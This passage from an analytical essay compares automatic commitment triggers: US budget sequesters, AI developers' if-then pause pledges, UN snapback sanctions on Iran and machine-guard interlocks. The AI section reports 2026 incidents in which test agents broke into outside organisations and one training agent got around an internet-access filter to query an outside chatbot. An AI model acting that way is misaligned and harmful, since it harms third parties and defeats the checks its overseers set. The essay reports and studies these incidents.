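The same act relaxed the targets and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. The table compares both sets of targets with the deficits that followed, in billions of dollars.

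| Fiscal year | 1985 target | 1987 target | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |

The deficit for 1989 was $17 billion over the target, well outside the margin, yet there was no sequester. The mechanism missed this violation because it tested a forecast made around the start of the year, and nothing happened if the forecast later proved wrong. Congress could also lower the forecast deficit without changing policy, for instance by selling assets or delaying payments.

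When automatic cuts were triggered, they seldom lasted. In *Budget Sequesters*, Keith (2004) counts three sequesters under the deficit targets. The $11.7 billion cut for 1986 took full effect. A $20 billion cut for 1988 lasted from October to December 1987, when a budget agreement replaced it. A later law reduced the 1990 cut from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion. The 1987 agreement is the best evidence that the threat of cuts could force a bargain, but the stock market crash the day before the cuts began also pushed the two sides to talk.

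In 1990 Congress dropped fixed deficit targets as the main control. It capped the spending it approves each year and added a pay-as-you-go rule, which required new tax cuts and benefits to be paid for. Compliance now depended on what Congress enacted, which it controls, rather than on how the economy turned out. The rules produced two small sequesters in their first year. A drafting error in a foreign-aid bill falsely triggered one, and Congress cancelled it. The other cut $13 from every million dollars of domestic spending. Congress mostly kept to the rules for much of the 1990s, but from 2000 it passed special laws to avoid cuts, and in 2002 it set the remaining pay-as-you-go balances to zero.

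### The cuts of 2013

The Budget Control Act of 2011 used the threat of automatic spending cuts, called sequestration, to press a committee of twelve members of Congress, six from each party, to propose at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact more than $1.2 trillion of the committee's proposed savings by 15 January 2012, the cuts would make up the difference.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026) explains how officials calculated the automatic cuts. They started with $1.2 trillion and subtracted 18 percent for the interest the government would save by borrowing less. That left $984 billion, or about $109.3 billion a year for nine years. Half of each year's cut, $54.7 billion, was to come from defence, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and half from other programmes.

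The committee failed to agree. A law passed at the start of 2013 delayed the cuts by two months and made them $24 billion smaller, but they began in March. OMB's report to Congress called the sequester "a blunt and indiscriminate instrument" that nobody had intended to use. The threat had failed because both parties preferred the cuts to the compromises on offer.

The automatic cut weakened steadily as a limit on spending. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) lists two-year deals in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019 that raised the limits on annual spending. The 2013 deal added about $22 billion each to defence and other spending for 2014. The 2018 deal added $80 billion to defence and $63 billion to other spending in its first year. Each increase was larger than the automatic cut to that half of the budget, so Congress had reversed the cuts and raised the limits above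 their original levels.

These deals were hard to pass, because changing the limits took a majority in the House, normally 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. But both parties had members who disliked the cuts, and each deal gave something to each side. The even split between defence and other spending was meant to make the cuts equally painful to the two parties, but it also gave both a reason to cancel them.

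### A penalty that Congress has never imposed

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 brought back the 1990 rule in a stricter form. OMB keeps two running totals of what new laws on taxes and benefits add to the deficit, one averaged over five years and the other over ten. If either total shows a debt at the end of a session of Congress, the president must order spending cuts to erase the larger debt.

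No president has ever had to order cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 measures between 2010 and 2025 whose costs or savings Congress wholly or partly excluded from the totals used to trigger cuts. Some were emergency measures, which the act allows Congress to exclude. The largest exclusion, about $3.9 trillion over ten years, was for a 2012 law that made most of the Bush-era tax cuts permanent.

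Congress has also passed five laws that reset the totals to zero. The first, in 2018, erased a credit, and the other four erased debts. Sometimes Congress moves debts to later years before erasing them. The pandemic relief act of 2021 contained no exemption and added about $1.9 trillion to the five-year account. According to *Medicare and Budget Sequestration* (Rosso, 2023), one law moved the resulting balances from 2022 to 2023 and another moved them to 2025. A third law then erased them.

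The tax and spending act of July 2025 was harder to exempt from pay-as-you-go. Republicans passed it through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes provisions that don't belong in a budget bill. While Congress was considering the bill, the Congressional Research Service (2025) explained that including an exemption could violate that rule. The exemption therefore needed a separate law, which would normally require some Democratic votes.

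CBO estimated that the act could require $415 billion of cuts in fiscal year 2026. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, would have lost about $45 billion, because the law limits Medicare cuts to 4 percent. Becker's Hospital Review's *CBO report warns of nearly $500B in potential Medicare cuts* reports that only about $120 billion of other spending was open to cuts. Eliminating all of that spending, along with the Medicare cut, would have produced only about 40 percent of the required savings.

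By November 2025, the five-year account kept by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) showed a debt of $529 billion a year. That month, a stopgap funding law set both of OMB's accounts to zero. In January 2026, OMB reported that neither account showed a debt and that no order for automatic cuts was required (Office of Management and Budget, 2026).

The size of this penalty probably made it a weaker deterrent. A threat to abolish dozens of programmes at once is hard to believe, and even the opponents of the 2025 act had little reason to let it happen, because their own voters would have lost services. The rule didn't stop the largest bills, though it may have deterred some smaller ones that never reached a vote and so can't be counted.

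### Why the Medicare cut stayed

The 2011 penalty's cuts to benefits and other spending that doesn't need yearly approval are the part that has lasted. They were due to end in 2021, but Congress has extended them ten times. In 2013, under these cuts, Medicare began paying hospitals, doctors and insurers 2 percent less than it otherwise would. Congress suspended the Medicare cut from May 2020 to March 2022 because of the pandemic and halved it for the next three months, then let it return in full. It now runs into fiscal year 2033. For fiscal year 2027, the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester* (2026) puts the total for all these cuts at $38.2 billion, almost three quarters of it from Medicare.

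Inertia can't fully explain why the 2 percent cut has lasted. It continues unless Congress votes to stop it, but the pay-as-you-go cuts would also have gone ahead without a vote, and Congress voted to stop them every time. One difference is that the 2 percent cut is smaller. Hospitals complain about it but can usually carry on, and Rosso notes that patients see few direct effects.

Extending the cut is also useful to Congress because CBO counts each extension as a saving, which can offset new spending in the same bill. Congress can spend the money immediately, even though hospitals may not lose it for up to a decade. The deals that raised the spending limits in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019 all extended these cuts by a year or two. The pandemic relief law of March 2020 both suspended the Medicare cut and extended it.

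The Medicare cut has survived largely because Congress found another use for it. The cut does reduce what the government pays hospitals, but some of the savings have paid for spending that the 2011 act was supposed to prevent, so it reduces the deficit by less than the yearly figures suggest. A company is unlikely to find a similar use for a promise to stop work on its main product.

### If-then commitments by AI developers

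In 2023 AI companies began to publish promises that resemble the budget triggers. Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must delay the model or stop work on it until specified safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute.

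His main example is a model that could coach an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give this person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 percent, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably withholds this help. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has them can undo the model's training to refuse such requests. A developer that can't do both should not store the model.

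Karnofsky argues for this partly on political grounds. People who expect such a model soon would get real safeguards soon, and those who think it is decades away can accept the same promise because they expect it to require little more than some testing. Researchers can also use the promise to decide what to test for, and companies have a reason to start on security early. Once companies have learned which tests and safeguards are practical, governments can write them into law.

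Members of Congress voted in 2011 for automatic budget cuts that they believed would never happen. This belief made agreement easier, but it also meant that many of them had never really accepted the cuts, and they tried to avoid them when the time came. An AI company that agrees to a pause because it expects never to need one may do the same.

The trigger is also harder to measure than a deficit. Nobody can test a model by asking amateurs to build and release a weapon with its help, so most developers use easier tests, such as biology questions, and treat a low score as evidence that the model is far from dangerous. A high score is ambiguous because the model may have seen similar questions in training, and a low score can mislead if the testers didn't find the best way to use the model. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting when a model comes near the threshold, but this also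 causes more false triggers.

By 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind. OpenAI's policy allowed further development of a model only if its risk after safeguards was below "critical", the top level. Anthropic promised to pause development and release where necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of its models' abilities. Google DeepMind's policy was vaguer about which safeguards went with which ability.

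None of these policies is strictly an automatic restriction, because no mechanism halts a training run when a test score passes a threshold. Engineers do build technical stops for AI systems that are already running. For training, the company's staff run the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to stop. In *Bowsher*, the Supreme Court objected to Congress keeping the power to remove the officer who triggered the budget cuts. In an AI company, the same management usually controls the tests, the decision and the text of the rule.

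Karnofsky acknowledged this weakness in the Carnegie Endowment essay. He wrote that voluntary promises should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the approach would eventually need outside auditors and regulation. He also suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its promise if a rival without similar safeguards came close to building a more capable model. Such a clause makes the promise easier to give, but it releases the company when competition is fiercest and a pause would be most expensive.

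### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the company's promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular risk reports.

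Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused development to work on safety while competitors continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Earlier versions of the policy had already reserved a right to lower the safeguards if a rival went ahead without them, so the change was smaller than some headlines implied. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, wrote that he had pushed for the change. He accepted that the old policy had given people the impression that Anthropic could not back out of its commitments, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

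Critics thought the company had given up the part of its pledge that mattered. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument has some force. A pause by one company does little good if rivals with weaker safeguards reach the same abilities a few months later, and a promise the company would break under pressure might be worse than an honest statement of what it will do. But the argument applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise and benefited from the trust it earned. The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. While several companies are close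 together, it usually won't have one.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did stop some of their work later that year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

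In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported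 that the company had shelved the October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In all of these cases, managers acted after something had gone wrong. They chose what to stop and for how long, and no published threshold required them to stop anything. OpenAI did report that a model had crossed a threshold when it classified GPT-6 Astra as "critical" for cyber risk on 1 September, but two days later it began to release the model to selected customers. The release may not have broken even the 2024 rule, which counted risk after safeguards, because OpenAI reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. But whether such a rule stops a release depends heavily on the company's own judgment of its safeguards.

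The pauses are evidence that some AI companies will slow down without being forced to. Anthropic paused some work even though it had already dropped its general promise to do so. But both companies also had ordinary reasons to stop, as any firm would after its products had broken into other people's computers. The pauses in training lasted weeks and covered only part of the work, except for OpenAI's September pause, which had no fixed end. The pledges were written for a harder case, in which nothing has gone wrong yet, but a test suggests that the next model is dangerous and a rival is about to release its own.

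On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Such evaluators could check whether a company is running its tests honestly and acting on the results. Outsiders have so far had to take this largely on trust. Unless the evaluators can also order a stop, their position will be much like CBO's after 1987, when it still published its own forecast but the president's budget office triggered the cuts.

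## The automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran

Unlike Congress and the AI companies, which can rewrite their own triggers, Iran could not change the one that the UN Security Council attached to the 2015 nuclear deal. Neither could Russia or China, its most powerful supporters on the Council. Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Council lifted its sanctions. If another party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Diplomats call this snapback. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025. The UN says the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China deny that they did.

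### How snapback turns the veto round

A Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. One permanent member can therefore normally protect a country from new sanctions.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* took this protection away from Iran. The procedure has four steps.

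1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

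The Council therefore votes on whether to continue the relief rather than on restoring sanctions. Russia can't use its veto to prevent the sanctions from returning, because blocking the resolution would bring them back. The United States, Britain or France can each end the relief alone by vetoing the resolution. They may not need a veto, since the relief also ends if seven of the fifteen members don't vote for it.

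Snapback fails closed. If the Council can't agree, or never meets, the sanctions return, because only the adoption of a resolution keeps them off.

Russia and China accepted this when the Council adopted the resolution unanimously, as recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). They gave up in advance a veto they might later want to use, so snapback is a commitment device for them as well as a threat to Iran. They gave it up for only ten years, after which the resolution would expire unless the old sanctions had already returned.

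The start of the procedure is much less automatic than the end, because no instrument measures significant non-performance the way an ignition interlock measures alcohol. One government starts the procedure by notifying the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance, and the resolution sets no standard of proof. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, supply evidence, but a government decides whether and when to act on it. The government that gave notice can also stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the parties have resolved the issue. The Council can stop it by an ordinary vote, which any permanent member can veto.

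The penalty could fall only on Iran. If the United States broke the deal, Iran could in principle send the Council its own notice, but the result would be sanctions on Iran. Iran instead gave a warning, recorded in the resolution, that it would treat the return of any sanctions as grounds to stop keeping the deal. Using snapback therefore risked ending the nuclear limits it was supposed to protect.

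### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018, in a presidential memorandum titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA". Two years later it tried to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire, but its draft resolution of 14 August 2020 won only two votes, its own and the Dominican Republic's. Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo tried to start the 30-day clock by notifying the Council that Iran was breaking the deal.

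The dispute was over whether the United States could still do this. Paragraph 10 of the resolution lists eight "JCPOA participants", including the United States, and the resolution has no procedure for removing a name. American lawyers argued that the list was a fixed definition, so leaving the deal did not end the country's rights under the resolution. Britain, France, Germany and most other members replied that the list described who was taking part in 2015, and that a state that had announced it was ceasing to participate was no longer a participant.

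The American reading has some support in the text, but it would let a country leave the deal and keep the power to punish the other side for breaking it, which the other parties are very unlikely to have intended.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the American notice, and its president declined to act on it. A valid notice would bring the sanctions back if the Council did nothing, so the other governments had to argue that this notice was invalid and had not started the countdown. In September the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but almost no one else treated them as in force, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

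### Thirty days in 2025

France told the Council that Iran had chosen in 2019 to stop carrying out its commitments and had since exceeded every limit in the deal. By 2025 Iran had enriched uranium until 60 percent of it was the type that sustains a chain reaction. The deal allowed 3.67 percent, and a bomb normally needs about 90 percent.

Inspectors could then no longer monitor the material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. These dates come from an IAEA report of November 2026, which Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

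On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council of Iran's significant non-performance. They offered to support extending the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with their concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. They could not wait much longer, because a notice given after mid-September would not have taken effect before the resolution expired on 18 October.

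On 9 September, Iran's foreign minister and the head of the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume at all declared sites, including the bombed ones.

On 19 September, the Council voted on the resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had held a veto.

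On 26 September, the Security Council rejected a proposal by Russia and China to extend the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026, to allow more time for talks. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions. France said that eight days of talks had failed because Iran would not take even minimal steps, such as disclosing where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

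The thirty-day period ended on 27 September at 8 p.m. in New York (midnight GMT), and the six earlier UN resolutions took effect again without any government voting to reimpose them.

### The legal objections

Iran, Russia and China mainly argue that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback by breaking the deal themselves. Iran's UN mission repeated this argument in Mehr News' *UNSC meeting abuse of authority to advance political agenda* (2026). The Europeans had not delivered the trade that Iran expected after the United States left, and in October 2023 they kept missile-related sanctions that they were due to lift under the deal. The International Court of Justice supported the legal principle behind this objection in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which said that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship.

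Britain replied that the resolution requires only a participant's notice. This reading of paragraph 11 is correct, because the paragraph does not mention whether the state giving notice has itself complied with the deal. France also denied violating the deal, and the Europeans had defended keeping the missile sanctions as a response to Iran's breaches.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, also called the process "procedurally flawed". But paragraph 10 of the resolution only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's own dispute procedure, and paragraph 11 does not make this a condition of giving notice. China adds that the United States caused the crisis by leaving the deal in 2018 and cutting Iran off from its economic benefits. This is fairly persuasive as history but weaker as a legal argument, because the notice was about Iran's conduct and came from three states that had stayed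 in the deal.

Iran also argues that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, ending all its provisions. It repeated this in a letter dated 2 December 2026, reported in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*. But paragraph 9 cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. The argument therefore works only if the August notice was invalid, which it does not help to show.

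The text supports the European case more strongly because Britain, France and Germany, unlike the United States, had not announced that they were leaving the nuclear deal. More governments also accepted the European case than accepted the American one in 2020. But no court has automatic jurisdiction to settle the dispute. In March 2026 Russia and China objected to holding a meeting about the restored sanctions, and the Security Council overruled them by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* describes the sanctions as "automatically reimposed". Neither the vote nor that description requires Russia and China to change their legal position.

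### Sanctions without a working committee

The restored resolutions include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on listed assets. Every UN member must legally carry out the Council's decisions, but the UN has no customs officers or bank regulators, so a shipment stops only if officials in some country stop it. Proposals to enforce treaties through AI systems aim to automate that step too.

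Western governments are applying the sanctions. The European Union reinstated its own measures within two days, and in November 2026 the G7 countries reaffirmed that they would implement the UN sanctions, according to Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026). In June, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined six Western states in calling on all UN members to apply the sanctions in full, as Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) reported, but the joint statement is not evidence of how strictly each country checks its ports.

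Russia and China are the largest gap in enforcement because they reject the sanctions altogether and could supply Iran with arms and technology. Britain has accused Russia of helping Iran evade sanctions and of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine.

Snapback legally restored two bodies for monitoring breaches of the sanctions, but neither has worked. The 1737 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it, consists of all fifteen Council members. A panel of independent experts is meant to investigate violations and report to the committee. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported in September 2026 that the committee had not met in the year since its return. It has no chair because members cannot agree on one.

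The panel never had any members. Russia and China rejected eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat had proposed in April 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed an American draft to renew the panel's mandate for a year, and the mandate ran out ten days later.

The votes show where snapback got round the veto and where it did not.

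| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue the sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed, as procedural votes allow no veto |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |

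Resolution 2231 reversed the veto only for the return of the sanctions. Renewing the panel took an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto, so eleven votes were not enough. Resolution 2231 could have renewed the panel's mandate automatically and let the Secretary-General appoint its members if the committee failed to agree. That would have produced reports on violations, though Russia and China could still have ignored them.

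Britain insists that the veto left the sanctions "fully in force", which follows legally from its view of snapback. In practice, a company that ships missile parts to Iran from a country that rejects the sanctions has little to fear from the UN. France is considering a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*. By October the United States was also pressing for a new multilateral body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Such a team can publish evidence without Russian or Chinese consent, but other governments may dismiss its findings as partisan.

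The economic effect of the UN sanctions is hard to isolate because the United States has had its own heavy sanctions on Iran since 2018. It has also been trying to cut Iran off from its remaining trading partners during the war that began on 28 February 2026.

### Inspections and the uranium

The inspections the Europeans demanded have not resumed at the bombed sites. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on 20 November 2025, the same day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for more reporting on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. The return of sanctions may therefore not have been the only reason.

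In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its inspection obligations, the first such referral in twenty years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but have had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The United States and the three European governments pressed Iran again at the board's November meeting, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*. Iran says inspections cannot restart while the United States threatens to attack it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

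Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. France says this would be enough for about ten nuclear devices. The agency no longer knows the material's location or condition, and it cannot conclude that all of it has remained in peaceful use. This does not show that Iran is building a bomb, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. If the programme has stalled, two rounds of bombing are a better explanation than sanctions.

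Inspectors cannot verify what Iran does with its uranium, and the UN has no expert panel to find out who is trading with Iran illegally.

### Did the threat change Iran's conduct?

Most of the evidence on whether snapback restrained Iran comes from the timing of Iran's decisions and from claims by governments that have a stake in the answer. Iran carried out the first nuclear steps quickly, and the IAEA confirmed them on 16 January 2016, which ended the old sanctions (UN Security Council, 2016). These steps are weak evidence that snapback worked, because Iran had to take them to get the sanctions lifted and so would have had reason to take them anyway. Iran then stayed roughly within the main limits until 2019, including for about a year after the United States left the deal in May 2018. Its compliance during that year is slightly better evidence, because much of the reward had gone by then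 and relief from UN sanctions was one of the benefits Iran could still lose.

The threat of snapback failed to keep Iran within the limits from 2019 on. Snapback was available throughout the six years in which Iran went from enriching uranium to 3.67 percent to holding a large stock enriched to 60 percent.

The threat of renewed sanctions probably failed to stop Iran's breaches partly because it was hard to believe. The Europeans wanted to save the deal, and Iran had warned from the start that it would stop complying if sanctions returned. Each new breach was also fairly small compared with the penalty, which brought back all six resolutions at once. Congress's pay-as-you-go cuts had the same flaw. A scheme that restored one sanction for each limit Iran broke might have been more credible.

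The American sanctions had also weakened the threat of UN sanctions. Banks and oil buyers that feared losing access to the American market had already left Iran after 2018, so the return of UN sanctions could do less additional harm. A threat to punish a breach works only if keeping the promise is clearly better than breaking it, and Iran was already suffering much of the punishment while it still complied.

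Snapback may have restrained Iran in less visible ways. Iran stopped at 60 percent enrichment and never announced a move to weapons grade, which would have made it easy for the Europeans to give notice. Fear of an Israeli or American attack would explain this just as well.

Iran signed the Cairo agreement twelve days after the European notice started the countdown, having suspended cooperation with the IAEA two months earlier. This was the clearest sign that the deadline had an effect. Russia presented the agreement as serious progress, while France said that Iran still refused to take concrete steps. Sierra Leone welcomed the agreement but voted against the extension proposed by Russia and China because it contained no dated commitments to restore access or lower enrichment. The deadline probably got Iran to sign, but the agreement did not reopen the bombed sites to inspectors.

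Once the sanctions had returned, the Europeans could no longer use the threat of snapback to get more concessions from Iran. They can offer to lift the sanctions in exchange for inspections, but lifting them now requires a new Security Council resolution, which the United States could veto.

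## Automatic stops in machines, aircraft and AI agents

The trigger for the UN sanctions on Iran depended on a legal judgement that governments still dispute. Factory machines have a much simpler trigger, because a guard is either open or closed. Aircraft that pull up by themselves have to predict a crash, which is a harder problem but still one of physics. Engineers now want similar stops for AI agents, whose limits often depend on what somebody has permitted.

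### Why workers disable machine guards

A guard on a press or lathe is a door or cover that keeps hands away from moving parts. An interlocked guard has a switch that detects whether it is closed. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the latest edition of the standard ISO 14119, the dangerous parts cannot run until the guard is closed, and opening it while they run triggers a command to stop. Some parts, such as a heavy saw blade, keep moving after that command, so a second device may hold the guard shut until the danger has passed.

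Unlike an ignition interlock, which mainly protects other people from the driver, a machine guard protects the operator, yet many operators tamper with it.

In 2006 Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose federation is now called DGUV, published a survey of metalworking firms. The general questionnaire drew 940 responses, about two thirds of them from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that people had disabled just under 37 percent of protective devices. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14 percent disabled permanently and 23 percent temporarily. The firms' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third. They may know the machines better than visiting inspectors do, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their own workplace.

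Inspectors also recorded 202 cases in detail. Disabling the device took about 12 minutes on average, and in roughly three quarters of cases nobody needed to make or buy a special tool or key. The machines were not especially old, as 58 percent dated from 1995 or later.

The most common motive was time. Faster work, pressure to perform and higher output accounted for 43 percent of the reasons people gave in the general questionnaire. Operators in the 202 cases also complained that the guard hid the part they were working on. Some had little choice, because about 30 to 40 percent of the machines whose guards people had disabled for setting up or for automatic running offered no safe way to do that job with the guard working. After disabling a guard for one task, people did not restore it for normal running in 69 percent of cases.

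Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. According to the insurers, someone who has opened a guard a thousand times without injury comes to think of doing so as harmless. Employers seldom corrected this impression, and they tolerated the practice in almost 60 percent of cases. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to do it.

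The employer is the key holder for a machine guard but has some of the same reasons as the operator to leave it disabled. The machine often produces more without the guard, so the employer gains, at least until someone is injured. A court that orders an ignition interlock gains nothing when the driver bypasses it.

A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, gathered 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated, on average, that people had disabled safeguards on 27 percent of machines. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 37 percent, because the earlier questionnaire asked about protective devices rather than machines, and only in metalworking. In the wood and metal industries, the new estimate was almost 40 percent of machines. More than half of the respondents thought the practice had become less common over ten years, which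 is better evidence of a decline than the difference between the two figures, though it is still only an impression.

Managers' attitudes seem to matter a good deal. Respondents whose managers tolerated the practice estimated that 33 percent of machines were affected, compared with 23 percent among other respondents. They were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by a disabled safeguard (37 percent against 18 percent). Part of this gap may arise because respondents who know what their managers tolerate also hear about more of the accidents.

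### Designing away the motive

ISO 14119 calls for switches that are harder to bypass. A designer can use a coded switch that responds only to its matching part, or place the switch where nobody can reach it while the guard is open. The control system can also check for a signal that never changes. A guard in normal use opens from time to time, so a switch that has signalled "closed" for a month is probably no longer detecting the guard's position.

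But the standard is also meant to remove the reason for cheating. An amendment, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), attributed tampering mainly to "shortcomings in the design of the machine". It let designers skip the measures against tampering if they had removed the foreseeable reason for it, for instance by adding special operating modes for particular tasks. A setting-up mode might let the machine creep forward with the guard open, but only while the operator holds down a button, so that the operator can see the work without disabling the safeguard. The 2024 edition titles the relevant chapter "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", where the amendment used the phrase "defeat possibilities" for what was to be minimised.

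KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article on the German findings, recommends that designers follow the same order, first reducing the incentive to tamper, then obstructing tampering, and then detecting any that still occurs. This seems right for a workplace, where most people who disable a guard are trying to do their job. It would not help much with a drunk driver, who wants to do exactly what the interlock exists to prevent.

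Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the change in the standard. In the later German survey, 63 percent of respondents named finding and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often disable safeguards, and about half named setting up and repair. Many machines apparently still lack a workable mode for those tasks, or have one that is too slow.

### The Therac-25

Manufacturers sometimes leave out the interlock themselves, as Atomic Energy of Canada Limited did with the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some patients died and others were seriously injured.

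An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the new machine and relied more on software. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at one in a hundred billion, without explaining the number.

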